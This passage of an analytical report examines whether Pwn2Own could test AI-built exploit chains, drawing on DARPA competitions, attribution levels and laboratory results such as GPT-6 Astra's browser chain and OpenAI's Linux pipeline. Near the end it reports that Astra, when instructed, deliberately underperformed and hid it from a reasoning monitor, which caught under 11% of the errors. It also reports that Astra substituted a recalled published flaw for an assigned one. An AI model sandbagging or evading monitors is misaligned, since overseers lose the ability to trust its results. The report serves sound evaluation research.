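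Xint's publications do not show whether its product built the Pixel exploit. The company usually advertises what its product finds, as it did in August when it credited Xint Code with discovering a critical flaw in Apple devices. As of early December, its news list had no item about the Cork contest. Xint would have had a strong commercial reason to announce an exploit built by its product, so the lack of an announcement is slight evidence that the product did not build it. But the vendors' 90 days to issue patches do not end until early January 2027, and the company may be waiting until it can also publish the technical details.

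Theori also had people who could do such work without Xint's product. Zero Day Initiative's *pwn2own berlin 2025 day one results* (2025) records that two of its researchers, Hyunwoo Kim and Wongi Lee, gained full control of a Red Hat Linux machine. They combined two flaws, one of them an n-day, and earned $15,000.

On 19 October, eleven days after the last results from Cork, Xint announced that Anthropic and OpenAI had selected it for programmes that give qualified organisations access to advanced cybersecurity AI. Access may have begun before or after the announcement, and even earlier access would not show that Xint used those models on the Pixel. Xint makes AI tools for finding flaws and came second, but how much those tools contributed is unknown.

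### Refused entries in Berlin

Berlin was the first Pwn2Own to reach its maximum capacity, and TrendAI says that ZDI closed submissions before the planned deadline. Hackread's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Hits Capacity as Rejected Hackers Release 0-Days* (2026) reports that ZDI closed registration early, on 7 May, but the rules had always set the deadline for 5 p.m. that day. Either ZDI closed registration a few hours early on 7 May, or Hackread's date is wrong and registration closed on an earlier day.

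The live format limits how many entries the contest can take, because ZDI's staff have to check the research, prepare the exact product and watch the attack for each one. According to Trend Micro's review, the contest received a record number of submissions and the organisers had to be selective about whom they admitted.

Hackread names several researchers who did not get into the contest. One, Ryotkak, had spent three weeks trying to register. FuzzingLabs had an attack on Oracle's AI database, which nobody broke on stage in Berlin. Ggwhyp publicly demonstrated the Firefox exploit that ZDI had turned away. A group called xchglabs said it had 86 flaws ready in products including NVIDIA software, Docker, KVM and PyTorch, and began sending them to the vendors and posting details online. Hackread says "dozens" of researchers published their findings but names only a few, and it wrongly lists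 GitHub Copilot as a contest target.

The 86 flaws that the group said it had found are not comparable to the 47 zero-days that contestants demonstrated in Berlin. ZDI's judges had seen working exploits for the 47, while some of the 86 may have been impossible to exploit. Even if all 86 were exploitable, the limit of one entry per target would have allowed the group at most five entries against the products named: three against NVIDIA's, one each against Docker Engine and KVM, and none against PyTorch, which was not a target.

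This mismatch will grow if AI makes flaws easier to find. OpenAI's system found 948 privilege-escalation flaws in Linux, but the Berlin rules would have allowed only one entry against that target. The contest can show that an entrant can produce a working exploit, but not how many.

TrendAI treats the contest filling up as a sign of how AI agents are changing security research. Hackread makes a similar connection, citing a suggestion from Palisade Research, an organisation that studies AI risks, that AI now helps researchers build exploits faster than traditional contests can handle. AI may well be part of the explanation, but ZDI had also split its single AI category of 2025 into four, and 27 of the 49 entries in the daily results targeted products in those categories. New products with a short history of attacks would have drawn more entries even if no contestant had used AI. The number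 of registrations alone is not enough to separate the two causes.

### The limits in Cork

Childs said ZDI changed the entry conditions for Cork because Berlin drew an overwhelming number of registrations and last-minute entries. The new limits were meant to keep the contest fair to all researchers.

| Condition | Berlin, May 2026 | Cork, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Past payments from ZDI | None required | At least $15,000, with up to ten exceptions |
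| Entries per contestant | One per target | One per target and five in total |
| Size of the contest | No limit in the rules | 80 registrations |
| Planned deadline | 7 May | 1 October, or earlier if the contest was full |
| Use of AI tools | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The $15,000 is a lifetime total and can come from earlier contests or from ZDI's regular programme for buying flaws. ZDI chooses the newcomers itself. Childs justified giving them places by saying that some people with great exploits might never have taken part before.

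ZDI's rules leave some doubt about whether its limits count contestants or entries. Registration would close after 80 "complete registrations", but elsewhere the rules use "registration" for a contestant who may bring up to five entries, which would make the limit 400 entries. Childs wrote of 80 entries, which is surely what ZDI intended, since even 80 could take 40 hours of attempts, not counting time to set up machines or explain flaws. Childs also promised places for up to ten new contestants, but the rules refer to ten "entry registrations", which two newcomers with five entries each might use up.

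ZDI did not have to settle the first question. On the eve of the contest, Childs announced more than 60 entries, well short of the overall limit of 80, so the limit does not seem to have kept anyone out of the contest in Cork. The payment threshold may have discouraged some people from registering, or some may have dropped out before the schedule appeared.

### An AI laboratory as a contestant

The payment threshold would probably be an AI laboratory's first obstacle, because a laboratory can be very good at finding flaws without having sold any to ZDI. OpenAI, for example, reported its Firefox flaw directly to Mozilla, and such reports don't count toward the threshold. A laboratory that learned of the threshold when Childs announced it on 21 July had 72 days to sell ZDI enough flaws and receive the money. Otherwise it needed one of the places for newcomers, which ZDI awarded at its discretion.

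The laboratory could also work with someone who has already qualified. The rules do not say whether one member's past payments qualify a whole team, so the laboratory would have to ask. A partnership with an established security company would be simpler, but the public would find it harder to tell whose skill produced the exploit.

Five entries would be enough to compete for the top places. Ikotas Labs, the overall winner in Cork, had at least four, which targeted a printer, a Samsung phone, OpenAI's Codex and the Pixel 10. A remote attack on the Pixel was worth 30 points, while most other targets were worth five or fewer. The limit therefore hardly affects a laboratory that wants to demonstrate one difficult chain, but it is a serious problem for one that wants to measure how often its model succeeds or to compare two models. The two models would have to share one registration and could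 not attack the same target.

However, the limits apply to contestants, not to the models they use. If a laboratory gave the same model to ten qualified security companies and each registered separately, they could make up to 50 entries in total without breaking any of the published limits. This must already happen to some extent with public models, since so many teams use AI and there are few leading developers. Readers can therefore learn very little from a list of contestants about how many exploits a particular model helped to make.

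Laboratories would also have to avoid their own products, because flaws must be unknown to the vendor and a laboratory would know of any flaw its AI system found before submitting it. Google could hardly enter its system against the Pixel 10 or Chrome, nor could OpenAI attack Codex or Anthropic attack Claude Code. Google would therefore be excluded from one of the three $300,000 prizes in Cork and, in Berlin, from targeting the most widely used browser. The rules do not stop a laboratory from attacking a competitor's product, so Anthropic could enter against Codex and OpenAI against Claude Code.

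A laboratory that won would have to give up its exploit and white paper, which become ZDI's property. Childs told Gibson that ZDI also uses lessons from the contest in training "our own research capability". He did not say whether he meant people, AI systems or both, but a laboratory might hesitate to give another company worked examples of its model's best attacks. The laboratory could still keep its method private, because ZDI does not require the prompts, the logs or even the name of the model.

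## Separating the machine's work from human help

ZDI pays for a working exploit regardless of who or what made it. Pwn2Own has no rule that keeps people out of the work or records what they contributed, so a test of AI systems needs to add one. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, has run two competitions that kept people out.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge

Seven automated systems competed in the final of DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. Each had to find flaws in programs that nobody had analysed before, patch its own copies and attack its opponents'. According to Lunge Technology's *Final Event*, the final ran for 96 rounds and a little over nine hours.

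DARPA enforced the ban on human help by physically isolating the machines. Under DARPA's *Event Information for Finalists* (2016), teams lost access to their machines 18 hours before the start. DARPA's *CFE Event Plan* (2016) required officials to then remove every wireless device and disconnect every cable that led outside. After that, only referees and appointed officials could enter the sealed area, and data could leave it but not come in. If a machine broke down, its team could not help, but referees would try to reinstall the system from discs the team had handed over in advance.

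The event plan, issued nine days before the final, included hashes of the scoring formula and the challenge schedule, so DARPA could not secretly change either one. Everyone who built, hosted or refereed the competition had to sign a certification that the systems had run autonomously.

Mayhem, a system from the company ForAllSecure, won the machine competition, as DARPA (2016) confirmed after checking the results overnight. Mayhem then entered the human capture-the-flag tournament at DEF CON, a hacker conference. The tournament's organisers had to adopt the machine competition's format so that Mayhem could take part. It came last, although at times it was ahead of some human teams.

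The systems attacked each other, but only in an artificial setting. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Data and Tools* explains that the organisers had the programs written specially and that they ran on DECREE, an operating system that exists only for such experiments. Mayhem's win is therefore not evidence that it could break into a browser.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, moved to real software. Seven finalists from a field of 42 teams built systems that used language models to find and patch flaws in open-source projects written in C and Java. *SoK*, a study of the competition by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), reports that the systems ran for about 143 hours without human intervention. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

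Under DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), submissions did not count once a system had exceeded either budget. DARPA could not seal the systems off completely because they needed commercial language models that ran elsewhere. It revoked the teams' access when the round opened, restricted internet connections to a short list, and required each system to log its use of models, including inputs and outputs.

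Scoring was largely automatic. Proof that a flaw existed earned up to two points and a patch up to six, and both lost up to half their value over time. DARPA then multiplied the score for each challenge by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of submissions that were accurate. A system that was right half the time kept 94% of its points, and one that was right a fifth of the time kept 59%. Pwn2Own has no such accuracy penalty because contestants discard their false findings before the contest.

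The systems found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted (86%) and patched 43 (68% of those planted, 80% of those found), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA originally gave the number of planted flaws as 70, so some sources give lower percentages. The systems also found 18 real flaws and produced 11 patches for such flaws. Zhang and colleagues, who had the full competition database, later counted 25 real flaws and 12 patched. DARPA then offered the finalists $1.4 million to use their systems on important open-source software. By March 2026 the finalists had found another 83 flaws, Cybersecurity Dive reports.

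DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, not per flaw found. *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* explains that a task could be a proof, a patch, an assessment of someone else's report or a "bundle" linking these together. It gives total spending in the final as $359,000, including $82,000 on language models. If DARPA divided that total by the number of successes, it counted about 2,360 successes. But even if all seven teams had proved, patched and bundled every known flaw and assessed all 13 reports correctly, there would have been only 1,939 distinct successes, so the count must include repeated submissions for the same flaw. One system produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw before crashing.

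Spending came to about $4,500 for each of the 79 different flaws found, planted and real. This figure includes the cost of patching and of several teams finding the same flaw, but not the two years of human work on the systems.

### What these competitions gave up

Testers who plant flaws know how many there are, so they can calculate the share a system missed, which they can't do for a real browser. But planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones. Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer, a program that bombards software with varied inputs until something breaks, and it found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. The organisers had made some of these flaws easy on purpose, to test patching. Anyone can also look for planted flaws by comparing the altered code with the public version, a shortcut that DARPA had to ban explicitly.

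The systems received the source code of every project and harnesses, small programs that feed data into the part of the software under test. A Pwn2Own contestant who attacks Microsoft Exchange or VMware ESXi has neither, and must work out how hostile input can reach a flaw.

The AI Cyber Challenge's biggest concession was to accept as proof any input that reliably crashed the program through a harness. Although the contest used real software, systems did not have to take control of the program, defeat ASLR, escape from a sandbox or combine several exploits. The Cyber Grand Challenge did have real attacks, but on artificial software, and neither contest tested a full chain.

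Keeping people out also meant that the scores partly measured whether systems kept running. Trail of Bits (2025), whose system came second, notes that the rules prohibited human interaction. That system showed no activity after the third of seven phases, and Theori's third-place system showed none after the fourth. Zhang and colleagues also found failures from full disks and faulty configurations, which an engineer might have fixed in minutes. Testers could let referees restart a stalled system, as DARPA planned to do in 2016, without letting its makers intervene.

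Even when no people were involved, it was often impossible to tell which part of a system had found a flaw. Most systems combined fuzzers with language models, and their logs were incomplete and out of order. The strongest evidence that the language models helped is that the systems found 22 planted flaws that the fuzzer had missed. An AI test could make this comparison routinely by running the same system with and without its language model.

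### Levels of attribution

DARPA controlled the contestants' machines, but most organisers do not. LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy*, for example, bans language models from a hacking contest for people, and the organisers admit they will not enforce the ban. An AI test must instead detect human help, but in both cases the finished exploit does not show whether a person or a machine produced it.

One solution is to require teams to submit records of how they used AI. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which teams could work with a model step by step, let an agent work alone, or combine the two. Teams had to submit their conversations with the model, the log of the agent's actions, or both. A correct answer received no credit if these records did not show how the team had reached it.

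General scales of autonomy already exist. One in *Defining AI Agents* (2026) runs from AI as a tool, which a person fully controls, to AI as a fully autonomous agent. For exploit chains, it is more useful to define the levels by the work done:

| Level | What the AI system does | What people do | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Finds the flaw | Identifies a flaw that nobody has pointed out to it | Choose where to search and write the exploit | Timestamped log of the search, with every instruction and all false findings |
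| 2. Writes one stage | Turns a given flaw into a working exploit | Supply the flaw and build the other stages | Starting materials, full log, every version of the code, and a repeat run |
| 3. Joins the stages with expert steering | Builds the stages and makes them work together | Suggest approaches, rule out dead ends, correct mistakes | Full log with the time and content of each intervention, hours of human work, an observer's notes, and repeat runs without the key hints |
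| 4. Works alone | Goes from the name of a target to a working chain | Set up the system and start it | Frozen copy of the system, observer, network records, full log checked against computing bills, and repeat runs |

At level 1, the log has to begin before the search. Antiy's *A New Paradigm for Vulnerability Analysis in Human-AI Collaboration* discusses Copy Fail, a Linux flaw from 2026. The researcher Taeyang Lee used his kernelCTF experience to choose which part of the kernel to attack before using an AI platform. If the log covered only the platform's work, the AI system would get credit for a search that Lee had already narrowed.

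For level 2, Calif's *Claude Wrote a Full FreeBSD Remote Kernel RCE with Root Shell* (2026) shows how much timestamps can reveal about human help. At 9:45 on 29 March, Calif, a security company, asked Claude to write an exploit for a flaw that FreeBSD had disclosed in its operating system three days earlier. Claude delivered one at 17:00, after about four hours of work, and the person in charge was away for much of the time. These times limit how much that person could have contributed, but they do not show what the person typed when present. Testers could settle whether Claude needed help by giving it the same advisory and instructions again, with no further human input.

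Level 3 is the hardest to assess, because the length of a human contribution is a poor guide to its value. A suggestion to examine a phone's video driver takes seconds to type but might save weeks of searching. Testers can measure the value of such a hint by repeating the work without it. If a system completes the chain in 8 of 20 runs with the hint and in none of 20 without it, the hint clearly mattered. The system might still sometimes succeed without it, since a system with a 14% success rate has about a 5% chance of failing 20 times in a row.

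Level 4 requires proof that something did not happen, which a log alone cannot provide. A developer could solve the hardest stage elsewhere and paste in the answer as part of the original setup. An observer and network records make this harder. Computing bills help show whether the log is complete. If the bill is for $40,000 and the logged work accounts for $10,000, most of the work is missing from the log.

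People can also help in advance by building knowledge of the target into the system. DARPA did not reveal the projects before the round and prohibited models that amounted to a lookup table of known flaws. Pwn2Own announces its targets months ahead, so a developer could fill a system with expert advice on attacking Chrome and then truthfully report that nobody intervened. Testers would need to freeze the system before they name the target. CSAW's *Cyber Reasoning Challenge 2026*, a student competition modelled on DARPA's, has teams lock their code before the challenges appear, and the organisers rerun that version during an audit.

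However, a failed repeat run does not prove that anyone cheated. If a system completes a chain in only 5% of its runs, ten repeats will all fail about 60% of the time. The developer should therefore report how many runs the system needed to first complete the chain.

### The STAR Labs exploit

Most accounts by exploit developers are much less detailed than these records. The account of STAR Labs' Linux exploit is one of the more informative. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Assisted Bug Hunt Uncovers Linux Kernel 0-Day in net/sched* names the exploit's author as Lee Jia Jie, an intern who had not worked on the Linux kernel before the internship.

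Besides finding and triggering the flaw, AI helped Lee with the timing. This was critical because the flaw is a race condition, so the exploit works only if several operations happen in the right order. Lee's changes cut the time needed to win the race from over 15 minutes to about five seconds. In the final tests, all ten runs succeeded, taking between 9 and 111 seconds. Lee found the AI useful for trying ideas quickly, but writes that it had "clear blind spots" and that his own judgement remained crucial, especially for fine-tuning.

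This account supports level 1 but not level 2, because Lee describes AI as speeding up parts of the work, not as writing the exploit. Lee explains the changes behind the most interesting improvement, a much faster race, but does not say which of them came from the AI. He also does not publish the prompts or say how many hours he worked. Repeating the work would be difficult too, because the version of Linux he had tested was no longer available when he wrote the account two months after the contest. He had to adapt the exploit to a later version for the demonstration video.

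The contest itself added no evidence because the organisers never ran Lee's exploit. TyphoonPwn drew lots for the order of the 11 participants, and Lee was eighth. The organisers closed the Linux category after three successes, before his turn. He later learned that someone else had reported the same flaw two days before the contest. He was not very surprised, since AI had found it "without much extra context".

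### Whether the division of labour matters

One could object that this record-keeping isn't worth the trouble, because real attackers combine people and AI in whatever way works best, and the victim suffers the same harm either way. The competition that Xi and colleagues studied offers some support for testing combinations. Teams that combined human guidance with an autonomous agent solved an average of 7.7 of 16 challenges, compared with 5.5 for teams with only an agent and 2.7 for teams that worked with a model step by step. But only three teams used the combination and two used an agent alone, and these teams may have been more experienced.

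The objection is right about what a skilled team can achieve with AI, since a test that banned human help would underestimate the danger from such a team. But when skilled people are scarce, the number of possible attacks depends on how much expert time each one takes. Suppose each chain takes 20 hours of an expert's time. An attacker with five experts working 40 hours a week can produce at most ten chains a week, however much computing power they buy. If the AI system needs no expert, computing power becomes the main limit. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that autonomous agents could also make it worthwhile to attack many unusual or custom-built systems that attackers used to ignore because breaking into them took too much manual effort.

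The two questions also need different experiments. To measure how much AI helps people, testers have to compare similar teams with and without it. A Pwn2Own win by a team that used AI does not show how much the AI helped, because nobody knows how the team would have done without it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) treats autonomous attacks and help for human attackers as separate risks, but it estimates the second by having AI agents solve hacking exercises on their own. Because no people take part, the results cannot show how much a person would gain from using AI.

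## What a public AI result would establish

Anthropic and OpenAI both described exploits that their models made in 2026, and some were full chains, so a win by an AI system at Pwn2Own would not be the first evidence that such systems can build one. Pwn2Own requires a current, patched target with default defences, a complete result, a finished exploit that runs without human help, and outside confirmation. How much a contest result would add depends on which of these conditions the laboratories' results already meet. It also depends on how much of the development work humans did, which Pwn2Own does not record.

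### Mythos Preview's browser exploits

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had written a browser exploit that joined four flaws. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the exploit escaped both the renderer's sandbox and the operating system's. They tested every exploit in the article with all defences switched on. Vendors had not yet patched the browser flaws, so Anthropic withheld the details, including the names of the browsers.

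How much of the work people did is harder to establish. For several browsers, the model found the flaws it needed to read and write memory and combined them without help. Anthropic's researchers then worked with the model to make the results more serious. One joint effort produced a web page that, as soon as someone visited it, let an attacker write to the operating system's kernel. Elsewhere, the article lists a browser exploit with a sandbox escape among those the model wrote autonomously, but this may be a different exploit. On the attribution scale in the previous section, the joint work would be level 3, and a chain the model completed alone would be level 4.

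Anthropic released hashes of its unpublished reports and exploits so that its results could be checked later, and promised to publish the documents within 135 days of reporting each flaw. A hash can prove that Anthropic had a certain file in April, but someone has to run the exploit to tell whether it works, which at Pwn2Own would happen in front of the judges.

In Berlin, a complete escape would have earned between $100,000 and $175,000, depending on the browser.

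The article also reports failures at two harder tasks. Mythos Preview found many Linux kernel flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them remotely. It also found a memory-corruption flaw in a program that runs virtual machines but could not turn it into a working exploit. However, the model could reconstruct plausible source code from compiled programs. Carlini and colleagues used this to find exploits for closed-source browsers and operating systems, and flaws that let them take control of smartphones through their firmware.

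### GPT-6 Astra's browser chain

OpenAI's September result is the browser result closest to the contest's conditions. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the model had to find and exploit new flaws in a widely used browser. OpenAI's experts could supervise for safety and check the results, but could not suggest ideas or steer the research. The model received a goal, the browser's source code, standard research tools and web access. It could also direct up to 64 subordinate agents.

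After 29 hours, Astra had a chain that ran code outside the sandbox. The experts found that the test copy of the browser lacked some of the defences in the released product. They asked the model to adapt its exploit to the official stable release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. Without that inspection, OpenAI would have overstated the result. Pwn2Own avoids this mistake because ZDI installs the target itself.

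After the initial instructions, the card mentions only one human intervention, the request to adapt the exploit, and it contained no technical advice. This is close to level 4. An auditor would still want the network records, because the model could look things up during the run. The elapsed time is also a poor measure of the resources used. If all 64 agents had worked throughout, 41 hours would have amounted to more than 2,600 hours of agent work.

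In a separate test, Astra wrote a privilege-escalation exploit for a hardened operating-system kernel within 12 hours. OpenAI reported the flaws from both tests to the affected developers and did not name the products.

Astra's results were less impressive in an outside evaluation. Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for offensive abilities, gave it 226 challenges based on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Some of Astra's attacks used zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

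The two evaluations' results may differ because Irregular's test environments had no access to the public internet, or because the two companies mean different things by "hardened". Chance could also have played a part. If Astra had a 20% chance of solving each of the seven hardest challenges, it would fail all of them about one time in five (0.8⁷ = 0.21). OpenAI's success shows that the model can break at least one current browser, but Irregular's results are a reason not to assume that it can break most hardened products.

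OpenAI released a specialised version, GPT-6 Cyber, to selected customers on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), this model produced evidence and reproducible tests for 81 new Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated high severity. That is a large number for a browser that Mozilla had already spent months hardening with AI. But a test can reproduce a flaw without taking control of anything, so these findings alone would not win even the renderer-only prize.

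### The Linux pipeline

OpenAI's largest exploit result comes from the automated search of the Linux kernel whose cost an earlier section compared with contest prizes. Leong (2026), in *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux*, describes how it worked:

1. Scout agents picked out the parts of the kernel most worth examining.
2. Analyst agents read that code and flagged suspicious logic.
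3. Triage systems tried to reproduce each suspected flaw in an isolated virtual machine.
4. Exploit agents tried to turn the confirmed flaws into working exploits against the kernel's modern defences, and drafted patches.

Radar Digital reports that the system identified 2,308 possible flaws, reproduced 1,724 of them, and wrote 1,169 working exploits. These exploits covered 948 distinct privilege-escalation flaws once OpenAI had accounted for variants and the fixes each one needed. The virtual machines ran a standard Linux distribution with its security protections on. People reviewed the findings before OpenAI sent them to the kernel's developers.

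Any one of these exploits could plausibly have been entered for the $20,000 Linux prize if it also worked on the Red Hat version that ZDI chose. Some would have been collisions, though. By the end of the ten-day run and analysis, developers had merged fixes for 61 flaws, were preparing fixes for another 43 and were publicly discussing 299. It is not entirely clear whether these were among OpenAI's 948. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* treats them as separate flaws, while *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a third of the flaws were under public discussion, which fits 299 out of 948. If all three groups were part of the 948 and did not overlap, 403 of the flaws were already known to someone else. That would still leave 545, and the contest accepts only one Linux entry per contestant.

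The run also produced new techniques, which the contest's novelty rule does not require. OpenAI examined a sample of 166 exploits and found at least ten techniques that were new even to the outside experts it consulted.

Each exploit starts from an ordinary account on the machine, so none is a full chain. Many of the 948 might be useless to an attacker who has only taken over a browser's renderer, but they are more dangerous where an attacker can already run ordinary programs. Hackaday quotes OpenAI's warning that a low-privileged account on an unpatched system should count as "functionally equivalent to root access for a well-resourced threat actor".

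OpenAI's figures also show how quickly this ability has grown. In June, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5-Cyber had produced 24 privilege-escalation exploits for Linux. The July run produced 166 and the October run 948. The June figure comes from a different project and may not be strictly comparable, but the July and October runs used the same research software, according to Bot Mutiny.

### Claude's remote exploit for Linux

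A Claude model exploited Linux remotely six months after Mythos Preview had failed to do so. The flaw, CVE-2026-98432, is a memory-corruption error in the code that sets up network connections. According to Hackaday, Xinyang Ge of Anthropic reported the flaw, and Claude wrote an exploit that works over the network and gains administrator rights without a login. The flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 on the standard severity scale.

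The exploit works only if the server accepts connections through multipath TCP, a feature that lets one connection use several networks at once, such as Wi-Fi and mobile data. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, enables the feature by default, and so do programs written in recent versions of the Go programming language. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins found about 2.1 million servers that accepted such connections. Kernel developers fixed the flaw in mid-October, but Ubuntu and Red Hat had not finished distributing the fix by 31 October.

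This exploit is hard to place on the contest's prize list. The Linux prize in Berlin was for privilege escalation by someone who already had an account. Breaking in over the network without an account is a much stronger result, and the nearest equivalents were the $200,000 prizes for Microsoft Exchange and Windows remote desktop. ZDI's requirement for a default configuration could also be an obstacle. ZDI would have to accept running a server with multipath TCP as normal use of the product, which seems reasonable given Hutchins's figure.

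The exploit depends on timing, but a failed attempt only drops the connection, so the attacker can try again. This would help greatly on stage, where each attempt can last ten minutes.

The exploit uses a single flaw, so it is not a full chain in the usual sense, but it leaves the attacker in the same position as a full chain would. Rules that specify an outcome would count it as a success, as with Tsai's Edge entry.

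### How the results compare with the contest's conditions

| | Mythos Preview, browser | GPT-6 Astra, browser | OpenAI's pipeline, Linux | Claude, remote Linux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Unnamed browsers with unpatched flaws | Stable release of an unnamed browser | Standard Linux distribution | Linux servers before the October fix |
| Defences | All on | All on after the second stage of work | On | Needs a server with multipath TCP |
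| Result | Sandbox escape, in one case up to the kernel | Code running outside the sandbox | Administrator rights from an ordinary account | Administrator rights over the network |
| Running the exploit | Starts when someone visits a page | OpenAI's experts checked that it worked | Agents ran the exploits in virtual machines | Can retry after a failure |
| Outside confirmation | Hashes, and reports to vendors | Reports to the developers | Kernel developers are reviewing and merging fixes | Kernel developers fixed the flaw |
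| Human share | Researchers extended some exploits | A goal, tools and one further request | Design of the system and review of findings | Not known |
| Nearest Berlin prize | $100,000 to $175,000 | $100,000 to $175,000 | $20,000 | None; similar server prizes were $200,000 |

Confirmation is the weakest point of these results, because a developer who fixes a flaw confirms that it exists but may never run the exploit. The results also don't show whether the exploits would work within three attempts on a machine that someone else set up, as the contest requires.

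### If an AI-made entry won

Suppose an AI system won a browser prize and its developer had kept the records needed for level 4. The result would show that the system could produce at least one exploit that worked against a named, current product, on a machine and date the developer did not choose. It would also address the main weakness of the laboratory results, because outsiders would have watched the exploit run and studied how it worked.

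The win would also rule out the possibility that the model succeeded by recalling a published answer. OpenAI ran into this problem with ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in Chrome's script engine, on which Astra scored 100%. In one task, the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different one published in 2024 and exploited that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second set from flaws that became public after the model's training data ended. Astra did well on these too, and used two previously unknown flaws in its exploits. A contest would provide the same safeguard without building a new set, but for only one result at a time.

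A win would not show how often the system succeeds. At the usual 95% confidence level, one win from one entry rules out only success rates below 5% per entry, because a system with a 5% success rate would still have a 5% chance of winning. Each entry allows three attempts, so a 5% success rate per entry corresponds to just 1.7% per attempt.

Selective reporting adds to the uncertainty. If ten developers each had a 5% chance of producing a winning exploit, there would be a 40% chance that at least one of them won (1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40). People would hear about the winner, but probably not about those that failed. The same applies when a single developer makes many runs. OpenAI's Linux results are much better evidence of frequency and cost, because they come from hundreds of exploits whose total cost is known.

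How much people would learn also depends on the target. A win in the Linux category would add very little to the 948 exploits for the same kind of task. A browser win would mainly confirm publicly what OpenAI has already described. People would learn more if an AI system escaped from a virtual machine or took over an up-to-date phone remotely. Mythos Preview failed to exploit the flaw it found in virtual-machine software, and the phone attacks mentioned by Anthropic and Irregular may not have been complete remote takeovers. Hyper-V would be an especially informative target, since nobody entered for its $250,000 prize in Berlin.

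### If it failed on stage

A public failure would be weak evidence that the system could not build exploits. In Berlin, skilled teams failed in four of their eight attempted entries against browsers, servers and virtual machines. An AI-made exploit could fail for the same reasons, such as a late update, an unexpected setting or bad luck.

A failure could even be compatible with a higher estimate of the system's ability than people had before the contest, because developers do not register at random. Suppose an observer starts with a 50% belief that a developer's system can build working browser chains. Suppose also that a developer without such a system is only a fifth as likely to enter, and would certainly fail, while half of the entries from capable systems fail on stage. The probability that the system is capable, given that it entered and failed, is:

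(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 1) = 0.71

Learning that the developer had registered would have raised the observer's estimate from 0.5 to 0.83, and the failure would have lowered it to 0.71. The result depends heavily on the assumption about who registers. If incapable developers entered as often as capable ones, for publicity, the estimate after the failure would be 0.33.

The reason for a failure therefore matters more than the failure itself. If the exploit worked on the previous version and an update then fixed the flaw it used, the system has shown that it can build a working exploit. If the exploit worked only on a test copy without the usual defences, as Astra's did at first, the developer may have misjudged what the system had achieved. ZDI's standard statement that an exploit did not work within the time allotted would not distinguish these cases, so the developer would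 have to rerun the exploit on both versions.

When a model finds nothing in a private test, another possible explanation is that it did not really try. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a set of questions and hide that it was doing so, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI did not present this as something Astra does on its own, but it means that testers can no longer rely on the model's reasoning to rule out deliberate underperformance.

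### If a team using AI won

Teams that use AI already win, but a winner's use of AI is little evidence that the AI helped. Most of the teams that TrendAI spoke to in Berlin had used AI agents. If 45 of 50 teams used AI and it made no difference to their results, about nine in ten winners would still be AI users.

Berlin had too few teams without AI for a useful comparison. If there were five, one more win would raise their success rate by 20 percentage points. These teams might also differ from the teams that used AI in other ways, for instance because experts with well-tested methods see less reason to change them.

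A win by people who could not have done the work alone would be more informative. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a remote exploit overnight and had a complete, working one the next morning. If someone like them won a browser prize, it would be hard to credit the win to their own expertise. But the entry conditions for Cork make such a win unlikely, because they select for experienced entrants, whose skill makes the AI's contribution hard to see.

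A win by expert contestants shows what a skilled team can do with the tools available to it, which is what a vendor most needs to know. This holds even if no one can determine how much the AI contributed.

### If no AI-made entry appeared

No Pwn2Own entry has yet been publicly recognized as the work of an AI system alone. This suggests that AI systems are not yet good enough only to the extent that a developer with a capable system would be likely to enter.

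Suppose an observer believes with probability 0.5 that some developer has a system capable of making a winning full chain. If such a developer exists, there is a 10% chance that it enters and says so. If none exists, there will certainly be no such entry. After a contest with no AI-made entry, the probability that a capable system exists is:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.47

The estimate has barely changed. The table shows the result for other assumptions, including an observer who begins with a probability of 0.95.

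| Chance that a capable developer openly enters | Estimate after no entry, starting from 0.50 | Estimate after no entry, starting from 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.49 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.94 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.66 |

The higher starting point is more realistic after Astra's browser chain. For someone who accepts that result, the lack of an entry is almost no evidence about whether capable systems exist.

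Repeated absences would lower the estimate only slowly. At a 10% chance of entry per contest, it would take 21 contests without an AI-made entry, or seven years at three contests a year, for the estimate to fall from 0.5 to below 0.1. Even this assumes that the decision to enter each contest is independent of the others, but a laboratory that skips one contest will probably have the same reasons to skip the next.

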